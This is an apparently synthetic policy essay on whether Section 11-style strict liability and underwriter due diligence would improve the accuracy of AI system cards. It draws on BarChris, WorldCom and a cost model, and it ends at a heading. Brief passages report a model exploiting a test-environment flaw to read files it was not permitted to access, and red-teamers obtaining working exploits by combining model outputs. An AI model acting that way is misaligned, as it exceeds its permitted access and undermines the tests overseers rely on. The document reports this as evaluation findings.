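# Strict liability and underwriter due diligence for AI system cards: would liability make safety claims more accurate?

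## System cards, registration statements and standards of fault

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the developer found and what safeguards it added. Customers, regulators, journalists and outside researchers read these cards to decide how far to trust a model. Few of them can check the contents, because the developer runs most of the tests and keeps the records.

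Companies that sell shares to the public also describe themselves to people who cannot easily check the description. The US Securities Act of 1933 requires them to file a detailed account before the sale, and Section 11 lets investors sue if that account is false or misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI developers and for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or review developers' safety claims.

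### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers attach a model card, in a standard format, to each machine-learning model they release. They intended it to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), and they drew up two samples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that flags abusive comments. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original template's nine headings. Under them, a developer describes the model and its purpose, the groups and conditions that may affect its performance, the training and test data, the measures chosen, the results, and any ethical concerns, warnings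 and advice. Fairness was a central concern. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by demographic group, so that a buyer comparing two models could see whether either worked worse for some people than for others.

Model cards are widespread, but many contain little about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of these, 498 had some form of card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Much of the safety text consisted of general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model or where it had failed. How much a card contained depended on which company wrote it and was almost unrelated to the model's number of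 downloads.

At the leading companies, the documents became longer and their purpose changed. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the change through eight releases. In its 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI relied on examples of risky behaviour and acknowledged that the safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle. For GPT-4o, it added a scorecard, which rated the model's overall risk "medium" because its highest score in any category was "medium", for persuasion. For o1, it warned that the test results were a lower bound, since further prompting or training might bring out more ability. By 2025, Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models ran to 124 pages. In it, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it had therefore released the model under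 stricter protections.

Other developers arrange the material differently. Google DeepMind split its account of Gemini 3 Pro into a short model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. Meta's report on Muse Spark gives the risk before and after safeguards. Samadi argues that all these documents now serve as the public justification for releasing a model, though developers rarely describe them that way. The EU and California already require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks.

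### What a 2026 card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

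| Part of the card | Approximate length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 pages | Tests against the thresholds for catastrophic risk in Anthropic's own safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and models that act against their developer's intentions |
| Cyber | 14 pages | Hacking ability, and how well the safeguards block its misuse |
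| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 pages | Responses to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 pages | Misuse of the model when it acts through software tools, and its resistance to hidden instructions in the material it reads |
| Alignment assessment | 49 pages | Deception, disobedience, honesty, and the reliability of the tests for them |
| Model welfare | 27 pages | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
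| Capabilities | 40 pages | Results in coding, science, professional work and other fields |

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. It has since released a successor, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and that model's card follows much the same order. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eight days later, covers some of the same topics. It has sections on the models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, on safeguards, and on OpenAI's internal use of the models.

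### Four classes of claim

The statements in a card this long can be sorted into measurements, records of process, judgements and predictions. Proving a statement false would take different evidence for each kind.

A measurement is the result of a stated test. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the share of replies that did nothing to further the harm. The share was 94.67%, give or take 0.73 percentage points, without the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's consumer website, and 99.53% with them. Anyone who had the model, the requests and the grading rules could repeat the test to check the figure. But the figure depends on how replies are graded. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as failures some replies that discouraged illegal drug use but also included practical detail.

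Records of process describe what people did. For example, the card includes a statement from METR, a third-party evaluator, that Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible, for 10 business days. Access logs and emails would show whether that is true, but not how much it should reassure a reader. METR noted that it had gathered evidence about the model's ability to do AI research and had not set out to verify Anthropic's compliance with any threshold. A reader who remembered only the 10 days of access could easily mistake METR's involvement for an endorsement.

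The conclusions that matter most for a release are judgements. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. Specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no specialist has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also pointed to the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. No single finding was enough to settle the question, so the company had to weigh them together.

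That weighing can be disputed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next card in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and asks what higher number would have triggered the biological threshold. Mowshowitz still agrees with the company about CB-2 but disagrees about automated AI research. Disagreement like this between informed readers does not by itself show that a judgement was false. A critic would have to show that the company did not hold the view or had no adequate basis for it.

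Predictions concern what will happen after release. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to raise far fewer false alarms for users than Fable 5's had. It based this on a test with samples of real traffic from two older models, in which the new safeguards blocked much less of the legitimate defensive work. Nobody could have known on September 1 whether the forecast would come true, and Anthropic holds most of the records that would show whether it did.

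One claim in a system card often rests on another. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for notable ability. Partly on that evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It applied corresponding safeguards, then judged the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low. A mistake in the scores could therefore have made the risk judgement wrong too. Samadi's main criticism of system cards is that readers often see the score and the conclusion without the rule that connects them.

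### Why Congress passed the 1933 Act

Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, after the crash of 1929. A House committee reported that year that about $50 billion of new securities had come onto the American market in the decade after the First World War, and that half of them had proved worthless. Promoters had sold many of these on thin or false information, and a buyer who sued for fraud generally had to prove that the seller had lied knowingly or recklessly. President Franklin Roosevelt asked for a law that would place the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller. The Act relies on disclosure and does not let federal officials forbid an investment because they think it a bad one. Unless an exemption applies, a company must file a registration statement before it sells securities to the public. The statement describes the company's business, managers, finances and risks,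 and what it will do with the money. It goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created in 1934, and the part that goes to investors is called the prospectus.

### Three standards of fault

Even careful companies can publish errors in a system card. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) on June 9 and posted corrections two days later. Some charts had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable", and the text gave the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on a test called Vending-Bench.

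Suppose the September card contained a similar slip. An employee filling in the table of responses to harmful requests copies the wrong row, giving Fable 5.1 Claude Sonnet 5's figure of 96.67% instead of its own 94.67%, and nobody notices. A business that needs a model with a low failure rate chooses Fable 5.1 because of the table, and later loses money when the model helps a customer do something harmful.

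Under strict liability, the developer is liable because the statement was false, even though the mistake was innocent and three people had proofread the table.

Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so under that standard the case would depend mainly on the proofreading. If a second employee had compared every figure with the test logs and still missed the error, the developer would not be liable, provided a sensible company would have thought that check sufficient. The developer probably would be liable if nobody had looked at the table before publication.

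The most forgiving standard for the developer is scienter, which requires that the developer knew the figure was wrong or was reckless about whether it was. A copying error that nobody noticed does not meet this standard. The developer could meet it if a tester pointed out the error before release and a manager published the table anyway.

Whichever standard applies, the error would also normally have to be material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable reader's decision. An error of two percentage points might be material to a business choosing between models with similar scores. Anthropic's June corrections also included a spelling change from "behaviour" to "behavior", which could not be material.

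### What "more accurate" means

A change in the law could make system cards better in one respect and worse in another, so accuracy needs a three-part definition.

Fewer false statements is the simplest part: the table gives 94.67% when the result was 94.67%.

A card also becomes more accurate when it has fewer misleading omissions. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce known software exploits, and never got a complete working one from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic also reported that in four sessions the testers got a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's output with the work of a less capable model. Reporting only the first result would have been accurate as far as it went, but it would have given readers too favourable a picture.

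The remaining part is that developers do not respond by making vaguer claims or none at all. A company afraid of lawsuits could replace the 94.67% with a remark that the model usually declines harmful requests, or drop the table. Either change would remove a statement that could be false, but readers would know less. Unflattering disclosures are most at risk. Anthropic disclosed in September that the new model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than its recent predecessors. It also disclosed that, during outside testing, the model had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access.

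Developers may also omit results from system cards for ordinary reasons, which makes it hard to measure how liability affects omissions. Anthropic dropped one hacking test from the card because models had reached the top of its scale, and it withholds some measures of how fast its own research is progressing because it considers them sensitive. Simply counting the results in cards before and after a new law would not distinguish retired tests from suppressed ones.

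Suppose developers were strictly liable for material falsehoods and misleading omissions in their system cards, and third-party evaluators who vouched for the contents were liable unless they had investigated with reasonable care. Would the cards have fewer falsehoods and misleading omissions, and would developers still publish as much, and as precisely, as they do now?

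## How the 1933 Act holds companies, signers and underwriters to account

Most of the leading cases under Section 11 are about what the people and firms that helped a company raise money must do to prove that they investigated the facts properly. A legislature that wanted to make third-party evaluators liable for a system card would borrow this part of the Act.

### Who can sue, and what they must prove

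The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, the current text of Section 11, lets anyone who acquired the security sue. People who bought on a stock exchange weeks after the offering have the same right as those who bought from the underwriters, provided their shares were registered under that statement. A buyer who already knew about the falsehood cannot recover, but the defendant has to prove that the buyer knew.

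The buyer must prove that the registration statement misstated or omitted a material fact. An omission counts if the rules required the company to disclose the fact, or if the rest of the document was misleading without it. The Supreme Court set out special rules for statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Courts judge the document as it stood on the day it became effective, which is when the company may begin to sell. A figure that was right in January but wrong by an effective date in May therefore counts as untrue, but a figure that only went out of date in June does not.

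In an ordinary fraud suit, the buyer would also have to show scienter and reliance on the false statement. Section 11 does not require scienter, and most buyers do not have to show reliance either, so a person who never opened the prospectus can recover. But anyone who buys after the company has published an earnings statement covering at least 12 months after the effective date must prove reliance, though they can do so without showing that they read the document.

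Congress added that exception in 1934, a year after it passed the Act, and shortened the time limits for suing. Buyers must now sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and within three years of the offering. The original limits were two years and ten years, respectively.

### Who can be sued, and who has a defence

Buyers can sue everyone who signed the registration statement, including the company, its chief executive and its top finance officers, who must all sign. Buyers can also sue every director, anyone who agreed to be named as a future director, and every underwriter. They can sue accountants, engineers, appraisers and other experts whose profession gives weight to what they say, but only over the parts those experts agreed to be named as having prepared or certified.

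Under the 1933 Act, only the issuer, the company whose securities are on sale, is strictly liable, though people often call the whole scheme strict liability. Proskauer's April 2005 client alert, *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, refers to "the strict liability imposed on underwriters" and then explains how underwriters can avoid it.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983) that an issuer has almost no escape from Section 11 liability, even when its misstatement is innocent, while the other defendants must prove their own diligence to avoid it. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Texas International Speedway sold more than $4 million of securities in 1969 to build a racetrack and filed for bankruptcy a little over a year later. The buyers sued under the general ban on securities fraud in a 1934 law, and the defendants argued that Section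 11 was the only remedy for a false registration statement. The Court disagreed because the two laws address different wrongs and only the fraud claim requires scienter.

For every defendant except the issuer, then, Section 11 works like negligence with the burden of proof reversed. An underwriter has to show the court what it did, so the plaintiff doesn't have to find out what it failed to do.

| Part of the registration statement | Defendant | What the defendant must prove |
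|---|---|---|
| Any part | The issuer | No due diligence defence exists |
| Ordinary parts, such as the description of the business and unaudited figures | Signers, directors and underwriters | They investigated reasonably, and they believed on reasonable grounds that the part was true and complete |
| Parts certified by an expert, such as audited accounts | Signers, directors and underwriters | They did not believe, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the part was untrue or incomplete; they need not have investigated |
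| An expert's own part | That expert | The same as for ordinary parts, or that the company misreported the expert's work |

Conduct is "reasonable" if it shows the care a prudent person would take in managing his or her own property. Congress adopted this standard in 1934. The original Act had held defendants to the standard of a fiduciary, someone legally obliged to put another person's interests first.

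A director or other named person who thinks the document is wrong can also avoid liability by resigning before it becomes effective and telling both the company and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in writing, that they will not be responsible for it. Resigning without giving this notice is not enough. Under a similar rule for third-party evaluators, one that disagreed with a developer over a system card would have to put its objection on record.

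Section 12 of the Act also covers people who sell securities using a false prospectus. The buyer can demand the purchase price back, with interest, unless the seller proves that they did not know the prospectus was false and could not have found out by taking reasonable care.

### BarChris: a prospectus for a builder of bowling alleys

For 35 years after the Act passed, no court ruled directly on how much an underwriter had to investigate. McLean (1968) gave the first detailed answer in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*. McLean, a federal trial judge in New York, went through the prospectus figure by figure and the defendants one by one.

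BarChris built bowling alleys. Automatic pin-setting machines, which arrived in 1952, had made bowling very popular, and BarChris's sales rose from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960. Its founders, Vitolo and Pugliese, found customers and supervised construction, but neither had the training to manage the company's finances.

Growth left BarChris short of cash. A customer paid a small deposit, BarChris built the alley, and the customer then paid the balance in notes that fell due over several years. BarChris sold most of these notes at a discount to a finance company, James Talcott, which could demand that BarChris buy them back if the customer defaulted. In May 1961, BarChris raised about $3.3 million by selling debentures, bonds that buyers could convert into shares. But the industry had built too many alleys, and their operators began to fail. BarChris filed for bankruptcy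 in October 1962. More than 60 buyers of the debentures eventually joined a suit against the company, its directors, its controller, its underwriters and its auditor, Peat, Marwick.

McLean compared the prospectus with the company's records and found a long series of errors:

| Item | In the prospectus | Correct figure | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 1960 | $9,165,320 | $8,511,420 | No |
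| Earnings per share, 1960 | 75 cents | About 65 cents | No |
| Current assets, end of 1960 | $4,524,021 | $3,914,332 | Yes |
| Sales, first quarter of 1961 | $2,138,455 | $1,618,645 | Yes |
| Gross profit, first quarter of 1961 | $483,121 | $252,366 | Yes |
| Unfilled orders, March 1961 | $6,905,000 | $2,415,000 at most | Yes |
| Possible liabilities on customers' leases, April 1961 | $825,000 | $1,443,853 | Yes |
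| Unpaid loans from officers, May 1961 | None, by implication | $386,615 | Yes |

The worst figure was for unfilled orders, which included $2,205,000 for six alleys that Tumminello had agreed to buy as president of six companies that didn't exist. He had paid no deposit, and the space on the forms for a list of equipment was blank. BarChris's own lawyer had told the other officers that the documents were not enforceable contracts. Investors read that orders had more than doubled from $2,875,000 a year earlier, when they had fallen.

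One statement was misleading even though it was literally true. The prospectus stated that since 1955 BarChris had been required to buy back less than half of one per cent of its customers' notes. By May 1961, however, Talcott was pressing BarChris about four customers whose notes came to more than $1.35 million. Talcott had not made a formal demand, partly because it knew the debenture money was about to arrive. The prospectus also implied that most of that money would pay for expansion, but BarChris spent more than $1 million of it on old debts, including the loans from its own officers.

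McLean treated some errors as immaterial. Sales in 1960 were 256% of the previous year's, not 276% as stated, and McLean doubted that anyone buying a speculative bond in a fast-growing company would have cared about the difference. He admitted this was a matter of judgement, since nobody knows what influences the "average prudent investor". No witness had to show that a real buyer would have decided differently.

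### What the BarChris defendants had checked

None of the insiders could establish a due diligence defence. Russo, in effect the chief executive, had arranged for Talcott to release $147,466.80 for a few weeks around New Year to make the company appear to have more cash on December 31. Kircher, the treasurer, argued that the lawyers could have found every relevant fact in the books. McLean replied that a man who knew the facts could not have believed the prospectus, and could not blame the lawyers for failing to ask. The founders were liable whether or not they had read or understood the document.

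Two outside directors had joined the board only a month before the offering. Auslander, the chairman of a bank, signed a signature page with no document attached and never saw the final version of the registration statement. Rose, an engineer, read an early version for about ten minutes. At a board meeting the day before the registration statement became effective, Vitolo and Russo told the directors that it was correct, and Auslander and Rose believed them. McLean held that being new to the board did not excuse them.

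Grant's case was harder. He was BarChris's outside lawyer as well as a director, and he had written most of the document. McLean watched him testify at length and concluded that he was honest. But Grant had copied large parts from earlier prospectuses, and BarChris's position had since worsened. He had not read the agreements with Talcott or asked to see the contracts behind the order figure. When Kircher told him that some executive committee minutes, not yet written up, concerned routine matters, Grant did not ask for the notes. The notes recorded discussions of customers' defaults and a list of 12 alleys that BarChris was building, or about to build, without contracts.

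The lead underwriter, Drexel, did more than the other underwriters, which made no inquiries of their own. One of its partners, Coleman, read reports on the industry and spoke to BarChris's banks. He and the underwriters' lawyer, Ballard, also questioned management at a series of meetings in March 1961. They asked good questions, including whether BarChris might have to take back any alleys, whether it operated any itself and whether it owed its officers money. Ballard insisted that the order figure must be "hard and fast". Kircher gave reassuring answers, several of which were false.

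Almost nobody compared those answers with the records. Ballard sent a colleague, Stanton, who had been a lawyer for about three months and had never worked on a registration statement. Stanton spent one day at the company, mostly reading the directors' minutes. He was also supposed to look at the major contracts, but he could later remember seeing only one, an insurance policy.

Peat, Marwick's audit had gone wrong partly because one alley had two names. Berardi, the accountant who did most of the work, was about 30, had not yet qualified and was leading an audit for the first time. He counted Heavenly Lanes as sold, not realising that it was the same alley as Capitol Lanes, which he had seen mentioned in other papers. BarChris had kept the alley and was running it itself. Before the offering, Berardi spent 20½ hours checking whether anything had changed since the audit and found none of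 the problems. He had skipped steps in his firm's written programme, and McLean concluded that he was too easily satisfied with "glib answers".

None of the defendants escaped liability, though the outside directors, Grant and the underwriters established their defence for the audited 1960 figures because they had no reason to doubt the auditor, Peat, Marwick. Some defendants argued that this protection covered the whole prospectus because lawyers had prepared it and lawyers are experts too. McLean rejected this, holding that the auditor was the only expert and that the protection covered only what it had certified.

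In holding the underwriters liable, McLean reasoned that the company already answers for what its managers say. If underwriters could escape liability by repeating those statements in good faith, being able to sue them would give investors no extra protection. Managers also want the underwriters to sell the company's securities, so the managers' answers may be too optimistic or, as in this case, deliberately false. McLean expected the underwriters and Grant to check statements against written records where that was easy, but not to carry out a second audit. By that standard, an evaluator that interviewed a developer's staff and never looked at the test logs would have no defence for a false system card.

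A judge who knows that a company has collapsed may think the warning signs were more obvious than they really were. McLean tried to guard against this. The investors claimed that BarChris had overstated its 1960 sales by about $2.5 million, and he accepted only $653,900 of that. They also argued that BarChris should have set money aside in case more customers defaulted. McLean agreed about only one customer, whose prospects were already very poor. He disagreed about the others because the officers had sincerely and reasonably expected no serious losses when they drew up the accounts.

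### WorldCom and the limits of relying on an auditor

In *BarChris* the underwriters could rely on the audited figures because they had no reason to suspect them, but WorldCom's bankers arguably had reason for suspicion. WorldCom was a telephone company whose largest expense was "line costs", which the U.S. Department of Justice described as fees for using other companies' networks. In June 2002 it announced that it had wrongly moved more than $3.8 billion of these costs out of its expenses, which had made it look profitable. It filed for bankruptcy the following month. Its final corrections came to about $76 billion and turned net equity of roughly $50 billion into a deficit of $20 billion (Cote, 2004, *In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation*).

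Investors sued the banks that had underwritten two WorldCom bond sales, of about $5 billion in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001. Weil's *Business & Securities Litigator* (2005) describes how little the banks could show they had done to investigate the company. In 2000 they had nine days to investigate, about as long as METR later had with Mythos 5.1. The only written record of their work was a memo in which their lawyers described one telephone call with the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and made notes on board minutes and public filings. In 2001 they held three calls, one of which included the auditor, Arthur Andersen. Sullivan assured them that there was nothing new to disclose, although WorldCom had begun disguising its line costs for that quarter, on his orders, ten days before the first call.

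The banks argued that they were entitled to trust the accounts Andersen had audited, since WorldCom's managers had deceived Andersen too. Judge Cote accepted the principle but held that the banks could not rely on the accounts blindly. They had a duty to look further if a "red flag" would have made a prudent person doubt the audited figures, and a figure in the accounts could itself be a red flag. WorldCom had reported far lower line costs in proportion to its revenue than its closest competitors, Sprint and AT&T. Both competitors' figures were available, so a bank could have made the comparison without WorldCom's internal information.

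The accounts for the first quarter of 2001 were unaudited, so the banks needed to show a reasonable investigation. They pointed to Andersen's comfort letters, in which the auditor told the underwriters what it had checked and whether it had noticed anything wrong. Cote wrote that the letters would be important evidence but could not establish the defence on their own. The banks had lowered their internal ratings of WorldCom's credit, and there was evidence that some had taken steps to limit their losses if it failed. Andersen's 2001 letters also lacked the usual statement about conformity with accounting principles. According to Weil, one banker thought this was important but advised colleagues not to get "too vocal" about it, because WorldCom was difficult to deal with on the subject.

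The banks also complained about the speed of modern offerings. Under shelf registration, a large company can register securities in advance and sell them later at a few days' notice. Bankers and lawyers had asked the SEC for a gentler standard in such cases, but the SEC had refused and advised underwriters to investigate throughout the year rather than start when the company wants to sell. Cote did not accept that the faster process had fundamentally changed underwriters' duties.

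Cote ruled that a jury should decide whether the low costs were a red flag and whether the banks' investigation was reasonable. The banks settled before a jury decided either question. According to *Breaking the Banks* (2005), 17 underwriters paid more than $6 billion, while Andersen and WorldCom's former directors and officers paid about $126 million. BLB&G (2004), a law firm for the investors, reported that the court approved Citigroup's $2.575 billion share in November 2004, which was a month before Cote's ruling. The suit combined Section 11 and fraud claims, so the total does not measure the cost of poor due diligence alone.

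WorldCom, BarChris and the speedway company were all bankrupt, so the issuer's strict liability was worth little to investors, who had to seek compensation from the banks, auditors and directors. These cases are not typical, because a solvent company will usually settle, leaving its underwriters with less to dispute. But an AI developer that went bankrupt after a disaster would leave its customers in the same position, and only a solvent evaluator or an insurer could pay them.

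### What underwriters do in practice

Underwriters now prepare for an offering with a possible lawsuit in mind. Their lawyers first ask the company for a long list of documents, including major contracts, loan agreements, board minutes and papers from lawsuits. The lawyers read these while the bankers interview senior managers, the auditor and often some large customers. The whole group then goes through drafts of the prospectus line by line. The underwriters ask for evidence for many of the factual statements, such as market data to support a claim that the company is the largest supplier in its market.

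The comfort letter covers figures that the auditor has not audited. In it, the auditor lists which numbers in the prospectus it compared with the company's accounting records. For recent unaudited accounts, the auditor may add that nothing came to its attention to suggest they need material changes. US auditing standards allow that kind of assurance about later changes only if fewer than 135 days have passed since the end of the last period the auditor audited or reviewed.

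Lawyers for the company and for the underwriters also write letters, stating that nothing they learned led them to believe that the prospectus was materially false or misleading. These letters normally don't cover the financial figures. Ballard's firm gave the *BarChris* underwriters an early version of such a letter, in which it said that it had no reason to believe the prospectus was untrue but had not verified what the company told it. McLean found it hard to reconcile that disclaimer with Drexel's understanding that the lawyers would inspect the company's records.

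Because Section 11 liability depends on whether statements were true at the effective date, underwriters repeat some of this work at the end. They call the managers again just before the sale and before the money changes hands, and the auditor updates the comfort letter. The calls are meant to catch problems like those in Grant's scissors-and-paste prospectus, where many statements had been accurate four months earlier but no longer were.

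Underwriters also try to pass the risk back to the company, which normally promises to reimburse them for losses from a false registration statement. The SEC regards such promises as unenforceable for liabilities under the 1933 Act, and a bankrupt company cannot keep them. An evaluator with a similar promise from a developer would have less reason to investigate carefully, at least while the developer was solvent.

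All this produces a thick file, which is useful evidence at a trial. But the file doesn't prove that the bankers learned much, since WorldCom's underwriters also had minutes, interviews and comfort letters.

### What a buyer can recover

Damages under Section 11 depend on how much value the security has lost. The calculation starts with what the buyer paid, or the original offering price if that was lower. Buyers who sold before suing subtract the sale price, and buyers who still own the security subtract its value on the day they sued. If they sell it during the case for more than that value, their damages shrink, but a further fall in price does not increase them.

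Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at the offering price of $20. After news that the prospectus was false, the investor sells them at $12 and then sues. The loss is $8 a share, or $800.

The defendants can reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause. If they show that $3 of it came from a slump that hit every company in the industry, damages drop to $5 a share, or $500. Because the burden of proof is on the defendants, any part of the fall that nobody can explain stays in the damages. The *BarChris* defendants blamed the buyers' entire loss on the decline of bowling. McLean would not accept that for every buyer, because the buyers had bought and sold at different times. He postponed the question until he could look at each claim.

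A second investor might have bought 100 of the same shares on the market at $26. That buyer's damages would still start from the $20 offering price, so the buyer could not recover the extra $6 a share. Nobody can recover more than the offering price under Section 11, so a company knows the most it could owe before it sells any shares. Liability for a false system card would have no such natural ceiling, because a customer might pay a few hundred dollars for a model and lose millions when its safeguards fail.

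An underwriter's liability is capped lower, at the total offering price of the securities it underwrote and distributed. A bank that placed $10 million of a $100 million offering could owe at most $10 million, though that may be many times its fee. An underwriter loses this cap if it knowingly took a benefit from the company that the other underwriters did not share.

Within these limits, liability is generally joint and several, so a buyer can collect the full amount from any defendant, who must then seek contributions from the others. Since 1995, outside directors have normally had to pay only their own share unless they knew of the falsehood.

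According to Proskauer, this complicated the WorldCom settlement. Most of the former directors agreed to settle for $54 million, including $18 million of their own money. The deal would have reduced what the remaining defendants owed by no more than the directors could afford to pay. Cote gave an example in which damages were $10 billion and a jury held the directors 30% responsible. The remaining defendants would owe $7 billion under the normal rule, but $9.9 billion under the deal if the directors could raise only $100 million. Cote refused to approve that term, and the lead plaintiff withdrew from the settlement.

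### Tracing shares to the registration statement

Buyers must also prove that their shares were covered by the false registration statement. This is easy in a traditional first offering, because existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months, so every share on the market during that time comes from the offering. Once older or unregistered shares are also trading, buyers can rarely tell which kind they have, because brokers hold shares in electronic pools.

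The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* in 2023. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, went public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell to the public and no bank underwrites the sale. About 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones were available from the first day. Pirani bought 30,000 shares that day and more later. After the price fell, he sued, claiming that Slack had said too little about its competition and the compensation it owed customers when its service failed.

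An appeals court let the case go ahead, reasoning that none of the shares could have been sold on the exchange without the registration statement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Section 11 gives a right to a person who acquires "such security", which the justices read to mean a security registered under that statement. Pirani could not show that his shares were registered, and in 2025 the appeals court ordered his case dismissed.

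The ruling did not depend on whether Slack's statements were true. Even someone who read those statements before buying shares would have had no claim without records that hardly anyone can obtain. Strict liability for system cards would raise a similar difficulty, because many people use a model through another company's product, and some of them could not prove which model or version they were using.

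### Arbitration and the 2025 change in SEC policy

Congress has not amended Section 11 since a technical correction in 1998, according to the amendment notes in the version of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in August 2025. The SEC, however, has changed its policy on where investors may have to bring their claims.

The 1933 Act voids any waiver of investors' rights under it. Since 1989, however, the Supreme Court has treated an agreement to arbitrate privately as a change of forum, not a waiver. Companies could in theory use their charters or bylaws to require arbitration, and some could also rule out class actions. For years the SEC's staff discouraged this by declining to speed up the registration of companies that tried. In September 2025, the SEC announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect whether it lets a registration statement take effect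 early.

The change matters most to small investors. Few people would hire a lawyer and an accountant to recover the $500 in the example above. A class action makes the claim worth bringing by combining it with thousands of others. If a company required each buyer to arbitrate alone, its liability would be just as strict in law, but far fewer buyers would enforce it.

But Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, amended its corporate law so that a company restricting where shareholders can bring such claims must let them use at least one court in Delaware. Lawyers generally read the amendment, which took effect in August 2025, as ruling out compulsory arbitration for Delaware companies. On that reading, only companies incorporated elsewhere can use the SEC's new policy.

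## What economic theory predicts about liability for statements

Even a strict law costs a company little if hardly anyone enforces it. A developer deciding how carefully to check its system card would consider how likely someone is to catch an error and how much the error would cost. A simple model shows how this probability and cost affect what the developer checks and whether it publishes at all.

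### A developer decides whether to check a claim

Suppose a developer wants to write in its system card that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with malware. Without further checking, the claim is false with probability p. The developer can pay c for a second team to rerun the test and correct any mistakes, which lowers that probability to p'. If the developer publishes a false claim, someone catches it with probability q, and the developer then pays L in damages and legal costs.

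Under strict liability, publishing without a check costs the developer qLp on average, and publishing after a check costs c + qLp'. Checking therefore pays if

c < qL(p − p').

As an invented example, suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false if the developer doesn't check it (p) and a 5% chance if it does (p'). A false claim has a 50% chance (q) of making the developer pay $10 million (L), so each false claim costs $5 million on average. The expected liability is $1 million for an unchecked claim and $0.25 million for a checked one. Checking saves $0.75 million in expected liability and costs $0.5 million (c), so the developer checks.

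The main objection to strict liability comes from the remaining $0.25 million. One checked claim in 20 is still false, and the developer must pay for it however good the check was. Publishing a checked claim costs $0.75 million in all, so the developer leaves it out of the card if it would bring in only $0.6 million of extra business.

A due diligence defence would change that decision. If a court accepts the second team's work as a reasonable investigation, the developer owes nothing for the remaining errors. The only cost of publishing is then the $0.5 million spent on the check, so the developer publishes and gains $0.1 million.

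| Rule | Cost of publishing unchecked | Cost of publishing after a check | What the developer does with a claim worth $0.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scienter, with an honest developer | $0 | $0.5 million | Publishes without checking |
| Strict liability, L = $10 million | $1 million | $0.75 million | Withholds it |
| Due diligence defence, L = $10 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | Checks and publishes |
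| Strict liability, L = $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.525 million | Publishes without checking |

In the last row, L is $1 million, which is also California's cap on the penalty for one violation of its AI transparency law, and checking saves the developer only $75,000. Under strict liability, checking isn't worthwhile until L passes about $6.7 million. With a due diligence defence, the threshold is $5 million, because a developer that checks escapes all of its liability instead of three-quarters of it.

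Ordinary damages may be too low for the same reason. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, states the usual principle that the expected penalty should equal the expected harm to society. Suppose each false claim does $5 million of harm, and a $0.5 million check on each claim prevents 15 false claims in every 100. The check is worth making because it avoids $0.75 million of harm on average. But if courts award only the $5 million and people catch only half the errors, the check saves the developer $0.375 million on average, less than it costs, so the developer won't make it. Damages under Section 11 never exceed the buyer's loss, so the expected penalty falls below the expected harm whenever errors go unnoticed.

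### What the defence rewards

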